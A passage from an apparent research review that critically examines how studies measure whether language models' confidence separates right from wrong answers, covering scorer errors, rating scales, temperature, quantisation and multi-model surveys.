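The model and its answers are the same in all three rows. In the last one, the correct answers that the scorer marks wrong are those in which the model already had less confidence, so its low confidence is counted as detecting errors it didn't make. This can easily happen if the scorer rejects long answers and the model assigns them lower probabilities. If the scorer does this to one wordy model but grades the others correctly, the wordy model will seem both less accurate and better at recognising its errors. This could explain the study's inverse relation.

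Santilli, Goliński and colleagues had already warned about length in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025). They tested eight measures of uncertainty with seven automatic scorers, four models and four sets of questions, and found that which measure seemed best depended on the scorer.

Many scorers, such as the common ROUGE-L, count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" gets a ROUGE-L score of 1, but "The capital of Australia is Canberra" gets 0.29 because five of its six words are missing from the reference. Several published studies set the threshold for a correct answer at 0.5, so the full sentence would count as wrong. The probability of a whole answer also falls as the answer gets longer. Long answers therefore tend to get both low scores and low confidence, whether or not they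 are right.

Santilli and colleagues tested answer length as a measure of uncertainty. Length competed well with the other methods when the scorer counted shared words or compared texts by numerical similarity, but it came last when another language model judged the answers. They also had four people grade each of 450 answers, and found that language-model judges agreed with people better than the other scorers did. They therefore recommend such judges, provided that researchers check them against people on each new task. A judge can still distort the results if the same model also supplies the confidence, because its mistakes in the two roles may coincide. When the model states its confidence, for example, the wording or style of an answer might affect both the rating and the grade.

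Random scoring errors are less harmful. Santilli and colleagues show that errors unrelated to confidence may pull AUROC towards 0.5, but they don't systematically favour any measure of uncertainty. We can work out the size of the effect. If a share a of the answers marked right are really wrong, and a share b of those marked wrong are really right, then

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

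In the second row of the table, a is 0 and b is 15/45, so the distance from chance shrinks by a third. It shrinks by the same factor for every measure of confidence calculated on the same answers, so the order of the measures stays the same. The order of different models may change, because a scorer can misjudge one model's answers far more often than another's. A missed share of 53 percent in one model is enough to change a ranking, even if the scorer's errors are unrelated to confidence.

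### The corrected results

After the correction, type-2 AUROC in the four models ranged from 0.760 to 0.847. Normalised metacognitive information ranged from 0.151 to 0.300, meaning that log-probabilities removed between 15 and 30 percent of the uncertainty about which answers were right. In three of the four models, normalised metacognitive information hardly changed with temperature.

Models can differ in accuracy without producing a gap of this kind. If 30 of the hundred answers were right and 70 wrong, with the same proportions of high, medium and low confidence within each group, the model's confidence would separate the two groups just as well, and the normalised information would still be 14 percent. Even so, the twofold difference may reflect better evidence rather than more efficient use of it.

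The study also compared the spread of confidence for right and wrong answers using a z-ROC, which is the type-2 curve after applying z to both rates. If confidence follows a normal distribution within each group, the points form a straight line whose slope is the spread for wrong answers divided by the spread for right ones. Equal spread would give a slope of 1. The slopes ranged from 0.78 to 1.18, and the order of the models was the same on both sets of questions.

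An AUROC doesn't show this difference, but a user might notice it. Take two models with an AUROC of 0.80 and the two extreme slopes:

| Wrong answers that pass the confidence cutoff | Right answers that pass, slope 0.78 | Right answers that pass, slope 1.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 41% | 26% |
| 50% | 86% | 90% |

The model with the slope of 0.78 is better for someone who can tolerate very few errors, because its confidence picks out a large group of answers that are very likely to be right. The other model is slightly better for someone who only wants to discard the worst answers. This comparison assumes normal distributions, and that assumption matters most at strict cutoffs, where there are few errors to check it against.

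All four models' confidence was least informative in science and technology. In the first version, by contrast, science and technology had the highest M-ratio of the four subject areas for Mistral (1.07) and for the base version of Llama 3 (1.20). The agreement in the corrected data is suggestive, because if each model's weakest area were random, all four would agree only once in 64 times. But the models aren't independent, because they answered the same questions and probably learned from much of the same text. Something about the science questions, such as the form of their answers, might explain the result just as well as a gap in the models' self-knowledge.

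Ranking the models by metacognitive information, but not by accuracy, gave the same order as ranking them by how much accuracy they gained from abstaining when confidence was low. Here too, the chance of a perfect match by accident is 1 in 24. The two measures were likely to be closely related anyway, because both are calculated from the same confidence scores and grades. Calculating them from separate sets of questions would be more informative.

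The possible gain from abstaining also depends on how accurate the model is to begin with. However good its confidence is, a model that is right 90 percent of the time can gain at most 10 points, while one that is right 50 percent of the time could gain 50 by answering only half the questions. It is therefore useful to compare models on both the gain and the accuracy that remains after abstaining, since the two can favour different models, as the Gemma and Mistral figures show.

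### Turning many options into two

Another way to deal with the missing d' is to change the questions. Wang and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into two-choice problems by pairing the right option with each wrong one. They presented each pair in both orders, so a question with four options gave three pairs and six trials. The two stimulus classes are then "the right answer is A" and "the right answer is B", and d' has its ordinary meaning.

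They then sorted confidence into a fixed number of levels and calculated their counterpart to the M-ratio, which is a fitted sensitivity divided by the actual d'. The table shows the averages over eight datasets for three ways of obtaining confidence.

| Source of confidence | LLaMA2-70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states a number | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Model lists candidate answers with its confidence | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
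| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Within each row, the more advanced models score higher, but the differences between rows are at least as large. For example, GPT-4 scores lower when it states a plain number than LLaMA2 does with repeated answers. The researchers also tested three other methods on GPT-3.5. Asking for reasoning first gave 0.38, while rephrasing the question and adding misleading hints between repeated answers both gave 0.56. A ratio for GPT-4 therefore means little unless we know how the researchers obtained its confidence.

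A more serious worry is that the ratio looks too stable across datasets, when that stability is the main evidence that it separates metacognition from ability. When GPT-3.5 stated its confidence as a plain number, the ratio stayed between 0.319 and 0.328 in subjects as different as school mathematics and business ethics, with a standard deviation of 0.003. In Servajean and Servajean's two-choice experiments, standard errors were roughly 0.02 to 0.06 even with 10,000 or 20,000 trials per task. Sampling error alone should have scattered the GPT-3.5 estimates much more widely, even if the model were equally efficient on all eight datasets. Stability also doesn't prove that the ratio is valid, since a formula that returned 0.32 for any data would be perfectly stable.

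The coefficients of variation for AUROC, 0.29 to 0.73 depending on the source of confidence, are also odd. Eight values between 0.5 and 1 can't have a coefficient above about 0.38, and four of the six sources exceeded that. Unless Wang and colleagues rescaled the AUROC, GPT-3.5's confidence must have been worse than chance on some datasets, yet its ratio was as high there as elsewhere. Their fitting rule, which requires accuracy to rise with confidence, could produce this result. They report no test on simulated observers with a known efficiency. Such a test would show whether the ratio reflects the ratings or mostly the fitting procedure.

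They did compare the ratio with behaviour on a task where models could decline to answer. Across nine combinations of model and confidence source, a higher ratio went with higher accuracy on the questions answered and better decisions about when to decline. This somewhat supports the ratio, but the nine combinations involve only three models, and GPT-4 would probably do better than LLaMA2 on this task for many other reasons.

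Pairing also changes what the test measures. A model may be unable to name the capital of Australia but still choose Canberra over Vienna, and its confidence in that choice is weak evidence of how it would rate an answer of its own. Some pairs are also much easier than others, and mixed difficulty can inflate an M-ratio. Researchers who want to know about free-form answers would do better to report type-2 AUROC and metacognitive information on the original questions, and to have people check the scoring for every model.

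## Experiments that change the confidence scale, the temperature or the numerical precision

When researchers compare two models, differences in confidence are mixed up with differences in accuracy, scoring and difficulty. They can avoid much of this by giving one model the same questions several times and changing a single condition. If they change only the confidence scale, for example, accuracy should stay nearly the same, so even a plain AUROC allows a fair comparison.

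### Round numbers

Models that rate their confidence from 0 to 100 use very few of the available numbers. *Rescaling Confidence* (Dai, 2026), which Dai and Wang later revised as *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on 1,000 four-option knowledge questions (MMLU), 1,319 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 817 multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Model | Commonest rating | Three commonest ratings together | Different ratings used | AUROC |
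|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42%) | 85% | 21 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 (36%) | 78% | 28 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51%) | 89% | 19 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 (39%) | 82% | 24 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 92% | 17 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 90% | 15 | 0.74 |

The AUROCs are fairly high, so a few distinct ratings can still separate right answers from wrong ones. But when the ratings cluster on a few values, users have few cutoffs to choose from. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different ratings on 872 film reviews, and more than half were 95. A user who rejected the least confident 23.6 percent of its answers would get 97.9 percent accuracy on the rest. The next available cutoff rejects 39.7 percent, so a user who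 needed 98 percent accuracy would lose another 16.1 percent of the answers.

Their remedy uses the probabilities behind the digits:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

If the model writes 95 but gave the first digit an 80 percent chance of being 9 and a 20 percent chance of being 8, the tens contribute their expected value, 88, instead of 90. On the film reviews, this weighting produced 630 different values, and 98 percent accuracy required rejecting only 28.1 percent of the answers. The finer values gave users many more cutoffs to choose from but ranked the answers only slightly better, raising AUROC from 0.661 to 0.670 across four datasets.

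Clustering can also distort comparisons between methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected. Agreement among four repeated answers ranked first of five methods, at 0.808, when they joined the points with straight lines, which run through cutoffs that don't exist. It ranked last, at 0.683, when they drew the curve in steps.

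Small models' confidence ratings cluster even more. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven of these models 524 trivia questions. On average, 92 percent of their ratings were 95 or higher, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) found similar clustering in a wider set of models, where the median model gave a rating of 90 or more on 91 percent of items.

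Cacioli also tried ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", but the results can't show whether words work better than numbers. Accuracy dropped below 5 percent in five of the seven models, and the other two seldom gave a readable response. The reason may be that the printed instruction includes a request for confidence in "the answer above" but no request for an answer first.

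Dai and Wang suspect that models prefer round numbers because these are common in training text. In two open models, multiples of five received 92 and 94 percent of the probability at the point where the model writes its rating. So the preference is already present in the token probabilities, but this result doesn't show where it comes from.

### Coarser scales, raised bounds and odd ranges

Dai and Wang then varied the scale itself. The prompt always described the lowest number as no confidence and the highest as absolute certainty. These are the M-ratios they report for five scales:

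| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | LLaMA-4-Maverick | LLaMA-4-Scout | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 0–10 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 0–20 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 0–50 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 0–100 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

Every model did best on the 0–20 scale, including a seventh added as a check. Accuracy varied by less than one percentage point between scales. The paper recommends 0–20 as an alternative to the usual 0–100.

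Raising the lower bound to 20 made little difference. Raising it to 60 lowered the ratio in every model, from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.43 for Qwen3-30B. The models mostly kept giving ratings near the top instead of spreading them over the new range.

Three unusual rating ranges, 0–73, 14–86 and 7–79, lowered the ratios by 0.06 to 0.10. Only about a fifth of the numbers in these ranges are multiples of five, but GPT-5.2 chose a multiple of five 72 to 77 percent of the time. The models had the most trouble with the range 3–38, where 9 percent of GPT-5.2's ratings and 21 percent of Qwen3-30B's were clearly outside the limits.

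### The formula behind the ratios

The counts of which numbers the models wrote don't depend on the choice of measure, but the M-ratios do. Dai and Wang describe the numerator of their M-ratio as meta-d', but the formula they print is for type-2 d', the difference between the z values of the type-2 hit and false-alarm rates. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses the same kind of index, but calls it type-2 d' and distinguishes it from meta-d'. Type-2 d' depends on the confidence criterion, which changes with the scale in this experiment.

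To compare scales, Dai and Wang convert every rating to a number between 0 and 1 by subtracting the scale's lower bound and dividing by the width of its range. They count a converted rating as high confidence if it exceeds 0.9, or 0.95 in a second analysis. A rating of 95 becomes 0.95 on the 0–100 scale but 35/40 = 0.875 on the 60–100 scale, so with the 0.9 cutoff it counts as high confidence only on the 0–100 scale.

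Suppose a model ignores the new lower bound and gives exactly the same ratings both times:

| Rating | Correct | Wrong | Counts as high on 0–100 | Counts as high on 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| 95 | 400 | 60 | Yes | No |
| 80 | 200 | 120 | No | No |

On the 0–100 scale, the type-2 hit rate is 0.75 and the false-alarm rate is 0.40, so the index is 0.93. On the 60–100 scale, the rates are 0.25 and 0.10, and the index is 0.61. The index falls by a third even though the ratings are the same and the AUROC is 0.69 both times. GPT-5.2's reported index fell by a quarter, from 1.84 to 1.38. The cutoff may not explain every drop, though. Gemini's index also fell, from 1.42 to 1.12, although its most common rating is 100, which counts as high on both scales.

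The same problem affects the peak on the 0–20 scale. With the 0.9 cutoff, "high" means only the top rating on the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, 19 or 20 on the 0–20 scale, and 91 or above on the 0–100 scale. The ratios could differ because the cutoff falls at a different point among the ratings each model tends to give.

Dai and Wang also calculate the ratio's denominator, d', from confidence and correctness, so the ratio, like the one-table M-ratios for open-ended questions, doesn't compare confidence with ability. For LLaMA-4-Scout, dividing the index by the ratio implies a d' of about 1.80 on the 0–5 scale, 1.87 on 0–20 and 2.00 on 0–100. A model's ability to answer questions shouldn't depend on the scale it uses for confidence afterwards, and Scout's accuracy was 72 or 73 percent throughout. Between 0–100 and 0–20, Scout's index rose by only 2 percent, from 1.52 to 1.55, while its ratio rose by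 9 percent, mostly because the denominator was smaller.

AUROC could show whether the 0–20 scale really discriminates better, but Dai and Wang report it only for the 0–100 scale. They list the paper's source, figures and citation data as released, but don't mention model responses from which others could calculate AUROC for the 0–20 scale. Some of their averages are also inconsistent with their separate results. GPT-5.2's accuracies on the three question sets are 85, 78 and 74 percent, but weighting them by the number of questions doesn't give the 81 percent in the overall results.

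They do report calibration by scale, and ECE is lowest at 0–20 for all six main models. But the size of this advantage depends on how the answers are sorted into bins:

| Model on MMLU | Bins | ECE, 0–100 | ECE, 0–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Equal width | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| GPT-5.2 | Equal number of answers | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | Equal width | 0.115 | 0.082 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | Equal number of answers | 0.078 | 0.075 |

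With equal numbers of answers in each bin, an improvement of about 0.03 shrinks to 0.003.

Merdjanovska and colleagues made a smaller comparison that avoids the disputed formula and uses the area under the stepped accuracy curve. They asked two models to rate their confidence from 0 to 9 instead of 0 to 100. Qwen3-32B scored 0.713 on the 0–100 scale and 0.716 on the 0–9 scale, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.771 and 0.773. Ten levels were evidently enough for these models, as one would expect if they use only about ten numbers anyway. The comparison didn't include a 0–20 scale, which might still be slightly better, but the present evidence for that is weak.

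### Temperature

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. If z_i is the model's raw score for candidate token i, the probability of choosing that token at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

Temperature changes how often a model picks the higher-scoring of two candidates, but it doesn't change their scores. If the scores differ by 2, the model picks the higher-scoring candidate 98 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 88 percent of the time at 1 and 73 percent of the time at 2.

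This led Cacioli to ask, in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, whether temperature works like the rewards in a human experiment, which move the criterion but leave sensitivity alone. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2. The measure of confidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If the analogy held, the AUROC should have stayed within about 0.016 of its starting value. On the TriviaQA questions it did this instead:

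| Model | T = 0.1 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | 0.738 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.620 | 0.713 | 0.764 |
| Llama 3, base | 0.751 | 0.836 | 0.857 |

The criterion moved too, in the predicted direction, so temperature affected both. Accuracy fell as the temperature rose. The base version of Llama 3 got 59 percent correct at the lowest temperature and 34 percent at the highest.

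Cacioli points out that the analogy is imperfect because people in a perception experiment see the same stimulus whatever the rewards are, but a model at a different temperature may write a different answer. The new answers can include errors that are easy to detect. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.75. A higher temperature then turns 20 of the right answers, picked at random, into wrong ones to which the model assigns a lower probability than to any of the remaining right answers. The AUROC rises to (40 × 0.75 + 20 × 1) / 60 = 0.83, although the model has no new information and its accuracy has dropped from 60 to 40 percent.

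*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), the 224,000-answer study from the previous section, reuses these three models' answers and adds Gemma 2. Accuracy again fell as temperature rose in all four models. But between temperatures of 0.3 and 1, normalised metacognitive information varied by only 0.009 for Mistral, 0.016 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 and 0.027 for Gemma. It varied by 0.103 for the base version of Llama 3, whose confidence became more informative as accuracy fell.

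It is odd that Mistral's AUROC climbs so steeply in one analysis while its information stays flat in the other. The second analysis covers a narrower range of temperatures and uses corrected scoring, which may account for some of the difference. Another likely cause is the way the first study grouped the log-probabilities into 20 levels of equal width. We can compare its AUROCs with those from the second study before the scoring was corrected, both at a temperature of 1 on TriviaQA:

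| Model | AUROC, first study | AUROC, second study before correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | 0.773 | 0.831 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.713 | 0.855 |
| Llama 3, base | 0.836 | 0.839 |

Levels of equal width put many answers in the same level when their log-probabilities are crowded near the top, as they are at low temperatures. Each of these ties pulls the AUROC towards 0.5. Raising the temperature spreads the answers over more levels and breaks ties, which alone would raise the AUROC. This explanation is not certain, because Cacioli reports that the AUROC remained stable when the levels contained equal numbers of answers. But it fits the base version of Llama 3, whose AUROC hardly differs between the studies and whose confidence improves with temperature in both.

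A lower temperature usually gives more right answers, and in three of these four models it makes little difference to how much confidence reveals about whether an answer is right. Temperature does affect calibration. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), which studied models that grade other models' answers, found the worst ECE at a temperature of 0 and the best at about 0.7 for most of them. Raising the temperature doesn't remove the preference for round numbers. In Dai and Wang's test on MMLU, 88 percent of GPT-5.2's ratings were still multiples of five at a temperature of 1, compared with 94 percent at 0.

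Cacioli also tried to move the criterion with prompts that encouraged bold or cautious answers. The cautious prompt made the two instruction-tuned models refuse 8 to 11 percent of questions, but it barely moved the criterion and reduced sensitivity. GPT-5 responded far more strongly to the risk warnings in Servajean and Servajean's experiment, but the two experiments' tasks and measures were too different to tell whether model size is the reason.

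### Numerical precision

Quantisation stores each of a language model's numerical weights in fewer bits, which saves memory and computing time. Many experiments on small models use quantised versions that can run on an ordinary graphics card, so it matters whether quantisation changes the confidence signal.

*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) began as a training experiment. In an earlier analysis, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 had its lowest M-ratio in science and technology, at 0.788, compared with 0.962 or more in the other three subjects. Cacioli therefore trained the model on 651 science examples meant to raise its confidence in right answers, and trained other copies on the same number of examples from all subjects or from geography alone. Cacioli predicted that the science training would raise meta-d' for science questions, and by more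 than the other two kinds of training.

After training, meta-d' in science fell from 0.66 to 0.54, and all four preregistered hypotheses failed. Cacioli then noticed that the diagnosis came from a version of the model with roughly five bits per weight, while the tests after training used 16 bits. To see whether this mattered, Cacioli gave the untrained model the same 3,000 questions at both precisions.

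| Subject | M-ratio, 5-bit | M-ratio, 16-bit | AUROC, 5-bit | AUROC, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.35 | 1.44 | 0.619 | 0.643 |
| Geography | 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| History | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Arts | 0.61 | 1.54 | 0.710 | 0.680 |

The rank correlation between the two columns of M-ratios is zero, while the subjects rank in the same order by AUROC both times. Cacioli concludes that quantisation changes how the subjects rank by M-ratio but leaves discrimination stable.

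The first half of that conclusion relies on the one-table M-ratio, which Cacioli later stopped using for open-ended questions like these. The April 2026 version of the quantisation study still uses it throughout.

Another, simpler sign that quantisation isn't the cause is that science had the lowest M-ratio in the earlier analysis and the highest in the new one, though both used five-bit precision and only the questions changed. If new questions can reorder the subjects this much, other changes probably will too. All eight d' values are below 0.9, and some are below 0.5, where the M-ratio is very unstable.

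The AUROC result is better, but "stable" overstates it. Arts fell by 0.030 and geography rose by 0.039, so the gap between the best and worst subjects shrank from 0.091 to 0.037. At 16 bits, the top three subjects are within 0.012 of each other, while each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02. The identical order is therefore partly luck. Cacioli's study of small models' stated confidence nevertheless cites this work as showing that AUROC is robust to quantisation.

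The mismatch in precision doesn't convincingly explain the failed training either. Science had the lowest AUROC of any subject at both precisions, so by that measure the training targeted the right subject. Cacioli argues instead that science had little room to improve because the model already monitored it well at 16 bits, with an M-ratio of 1.44. The training doubled the average log-probability gap between right and wrong science answers, from 0.076 to 0.152. But if it also doubled the spread within each group, the two groups would overlap as much as before and the AUROC wouldn't change. The AUROC after training would show whether this happened, but Cacioli doesn't report it.

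Other studies suggest that the number of bits matters a good deal. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found only minor changes in average confidence overall, with slightly lower confidence at four bits in most cases, and drops of more than 10 percent in a few. Those are changes in level. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) measured discrimination in a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, using the probability of its chosen option as confidence:

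| Bits per weight | Accuracy | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49% | 67% | 0.683 |
| 6 | 51% | 68% | 0.686 |
| 4 | 35% | 68% | 0.560 |
| 3 | 25% | 77% | 0.499 |

Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well at six bits as at eight, but most of this separation was lost at four bits and all of it at three. Accuracy collapsed at the same time, so we would expect at least part of the fall in AUROC from a model that has started guessing. Mean confidence was nevertheless highest in the least accurate version.

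Averaging the probabilities over four different orders of the options recovered some of the discrimination lost at four bits, raising the AUROC from 0.560 to 0.658 and accuracy from 35 to 48 percent. At three bits, the same averaging gave an AUROC of only 0.518, and accuracy stayed at 26 percent.

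## Surveys of many models and subjects

In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) compared how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones across models and subjects. The study gave 33 models the same 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 from each of six groups of subjects. The models picked one of four options and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, with a new conversation for each question and a temperature of 0.

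| Family | Models | Mean type-2 AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 0.777 | 0.708–0.806 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 0.740 | 0.716–0.769 |
| Zhipu | 1 | 0.697 | – |
| OpenAI | 5 | 0.695 | 0.582–0.800 |
| Google Gemini | 7 | 0.693 | 0.623–0.765 |
| Qwen | 4 | 0.669 | 0.621–0.745 |
| Google Gemma | 5 | 0.573 | 0.498–0.771 |

Gemma 3 1B has the lowest AUROC, 0.498, and Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, 0.806. Accuracy doesn't explain all of this spread. GPT-5.4 and GPT-oss-20B, an open model, have similar accuracy (90 and 88 percent, going by the error counts), but their AUROCs are 0.649 and 0.793.

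The overall scores are fairly stable. When Cacioli split the questions into random halves, the models' AUROCs in the two halves correlated at 0.87. But small gaps between models mean little. Zhipu's GLM-5 had an AUROC of 0.697 on the 598 questions it completed before its run broke off, and 0.759 on the same questions three months later.

Cacioli, an independent researcher, also carried out the temperature and quantisation studies and most of the other surveys of this kind. No other group seems to have repeated them, and Cacioli has revised several results after finding errors. In the first version of the Atlas, for example, GPT-oss-120B had an AUROC of 0.530, which Cacioli presented as a distinct kind of failure. But the software had filled in a confidence of 50 for 980 of the 1,500 questions because it couldn't find a rating in the model's replies. Without those values, the AUROC is 0.800.

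### Differences between subjects

| Subject group | Mean AUROC of the 33 models |
|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

The applied group, which includes law, medicine and accounting, leads the lowest group by 0.098, with a 95 percent interval of 0.073 to 0.129. Cacioli resampled the questions 500 times, and the applied group came first every time. Natural science and formal reasoning each finished in the bottom two in more than 90 percent of the samples. The order of the middle groups and the applied group's lead over factual recall are uncertain.

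The applied questions were the hardest, with a mean accuracy of 83 percent, compared with 92 percent in the humanities. Harder questions should lower the AUROC, both because an ideal observer has less evidence and because more of the right answers are lucky guesses. A mixture of easy and hard subjects within the applied group might still have raised it, since a model can then get a higher AUROC just by being less confident in the hard subjects.

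Cacioli suggests that applied questions depend on specific facts, which a model either knows or doesn't, while on a formal problem it can go wrong after several plausible steps, but nobody has tested this. The groups are also rather arbitrary, because across models, the AUROCs of two subjects in the same group are no more correlated than those of two subjects in different groups. Natural science does badly here with stated confidence, as it did with token log-probabilities in four small models, but Cacioli conducted both studies.

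The results by subject are much weaker for individual models. The most striking case is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed 981 questions and has an overall AUROC of 0.712.

| Subject group | Questions | Errors | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 165 | 17 | 0.889 | 0.794–0.960 |
| Social and moral | 150 | 15 | 0.754 | 0.623–0.893 |
| Humanities | 160 | 6 | 0.623 | 0.449–0.844 |
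| Factual recall | 172 | 11 | 0.619 | 0.484–0.788 |
| Formal reasoning | 163 | 6 | 0.573 | 0.478–0.777 |
| Natural science | 171 | 7 | 0.485 | 0.469–0.497 |

The science score of 0.485 depends on only seven errors, yet it has the narrowest interval in the table. The likely reason is that the model gave its top rating to all seven errors and to about 159 of the 164 right answers, which would produce a score of 0.485. Cacioli calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the observed answers. If no observed error had a low rating, no new sample can contain one, so the interval is far too narrow.

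If Gemini 2.5 Pro gave lower ratings to 35 percent of its science errors, its true AUROC would be about 0.66, but there would still be about a 5 percent chance that none of the seven errors in the sample had a lower rating. A few mistakes in the answer key would also matter, because confident right answers would be marked as errors. Gemini also has the widest spread across subjects of all 33 models, and the most extreme of many noisy results usually exaggerates the true difference. The gap between applied subjects and science is probably real for this model, but the data don't establish that its confidence separates right from wrong science answers no better than chance.

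Most of the 198 combinations of model and subject group also have too few errors for a precise estimate. The median number of errors is 20, 28 combinations have fewer than 10, and the median interval is 0.20 wide. When Cacioli compared each model's six scores between random halves of the questions, the median correlation was only 0.16. Cacioli therefore advises against using the Atlas to look up one model's strengths and weaknesses.

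### What changes between generations

A new model can have a higher AUROC because it gives its errors lower confidence or because it no longer makes the errors that an older model made with high confidence. To separate these two causes, Cacioli looked at questions that an older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70.

Gemma's AUROC rose from 0.565 in Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 in Gemma 4 31B. The newer model correctly answered 83 percent of the 321 questions that the older one had confidently got wrong. On the rest, its confidence was only 3 points lower than the older model's, and its confidence in its 32 new errors averaged 91. A user would see fewer errors, but the remaining ones would still come with high confidence.

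Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered only 35 percent of the 80 questions that Opus 4.1 had confidently answered wrong, and it was 8 points less confident than Opus 4.1 on the rest. Cacioli calls this a gain in monitoring. But Opus 4.5 was also 8 points less confident on those it got right, so it may be less confident on hard questions rather than better at recognizing its own errors. Either change would raise the AUROC, because models make more errors on hard questions.

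### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Another survey, *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026), replaced the rating with two decisions. Twenty models answered 524 questions, and after each answer they chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was right. Five of the six parts cover learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the abilities listed in Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI*, which announced a competition for new benchmarks. These parts have 452 two-option questions. The sixth has 72 free-text questions and tests whether a model asks for a hint or declines before it answers.

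The main measure is the withdraw delta, the share of wrong answers that the model withdraws minus the share of right answers that it withdraws. Cacioli used it, together with the overall rate of keeping answers, to define three profiles:

| Profile | Definition | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket confidence | Keeps at least 95% of answers | 5 |
| Blanket withdrawal | Keeps at most 10% of answers | 1 |
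| Selective sensitivity | Withdraw delta of at least 15 percentage points | 8 |

The other six models fit none of these profiles overall. Moving the thresholds by 5 points changes the profile of 9 or 10 of the 20 models, so the profiles are better read as descriptions than as natural types.

The original results also included a serious grading fault. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, whose corrected version dates from November 2026, Cacioli reports that 83 of the 168 supposed errors in the free-text part were correct answers, or 73 by a stricter count. The software had also recorded refusals by DeepSeek-R1 as confident errors, which made the model's confidence seem badly inverted. The corrected analysis leaves this part out. Here are six of the models on the 452 two-option questions, with the AUROC that follows from the decision to keep or withdraw:

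| Model | Wrong answers withdrawn | Right answers withdrawn | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 of 47 | 78 of 405 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 42 of 87 | 138 of 365 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 30 | 0 of 422 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 80B Thinking | 1 of 27 | 3 of 425 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 24 | 17 of 428 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 of 6 | 422 of 446 | Too few errors |

GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same AUROC, but their decisions would be useful in different ways. Gemini withdrew three answers and all three were wrong, which would happen by chance about one time in 4,000. GPT-5.4 nano withdrew 180 answers, and 23 percent of them were wrong, hardly more than its overall error rate of 19 percent. A binary choice gives only one point on the type-2 curve, so it can't show whether Gemini would have caught more errors with a less strict cutoff.

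A model that keeps all its answers may still be able to recognise its errors. On a question with two options, it gives the option it considers more likely at least a 50 percent chance of being right. The sample questions in Cacioli's paper set no penalty for a wrong answer, so keeping every answer is a sensible policy. Researchers could separate the effect of this policy from the model's ability to recognise errors by asking for a confidence rating, or by stating how much worse an error is than a withdrawal.

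Cacioli also describes the rankings by accuracy and by withdraw delta as largely inverted, but the reported correlation between them is 0.16, which is close to zero and, if anything, positive. To support the claim of inversion, the paper cites the inverse ranking from the four-model study of open questions, which Cacioli later withdrew.

### Checking the ratings before scoring them

*Screen Before You Interpret* takes its main idea from clinical psychology. Someone who answers "true" to every item of a personality questionnaire will score high on several clinical scales, although the answers are no evidence about that person. Questionnaires such as the MMPI-3 therefore include validity scales, which detect random answers, uniform answers, and exaggerated or minimised problems. Clinicians read these scales first and, if these show a problem, don't interpret the rest.

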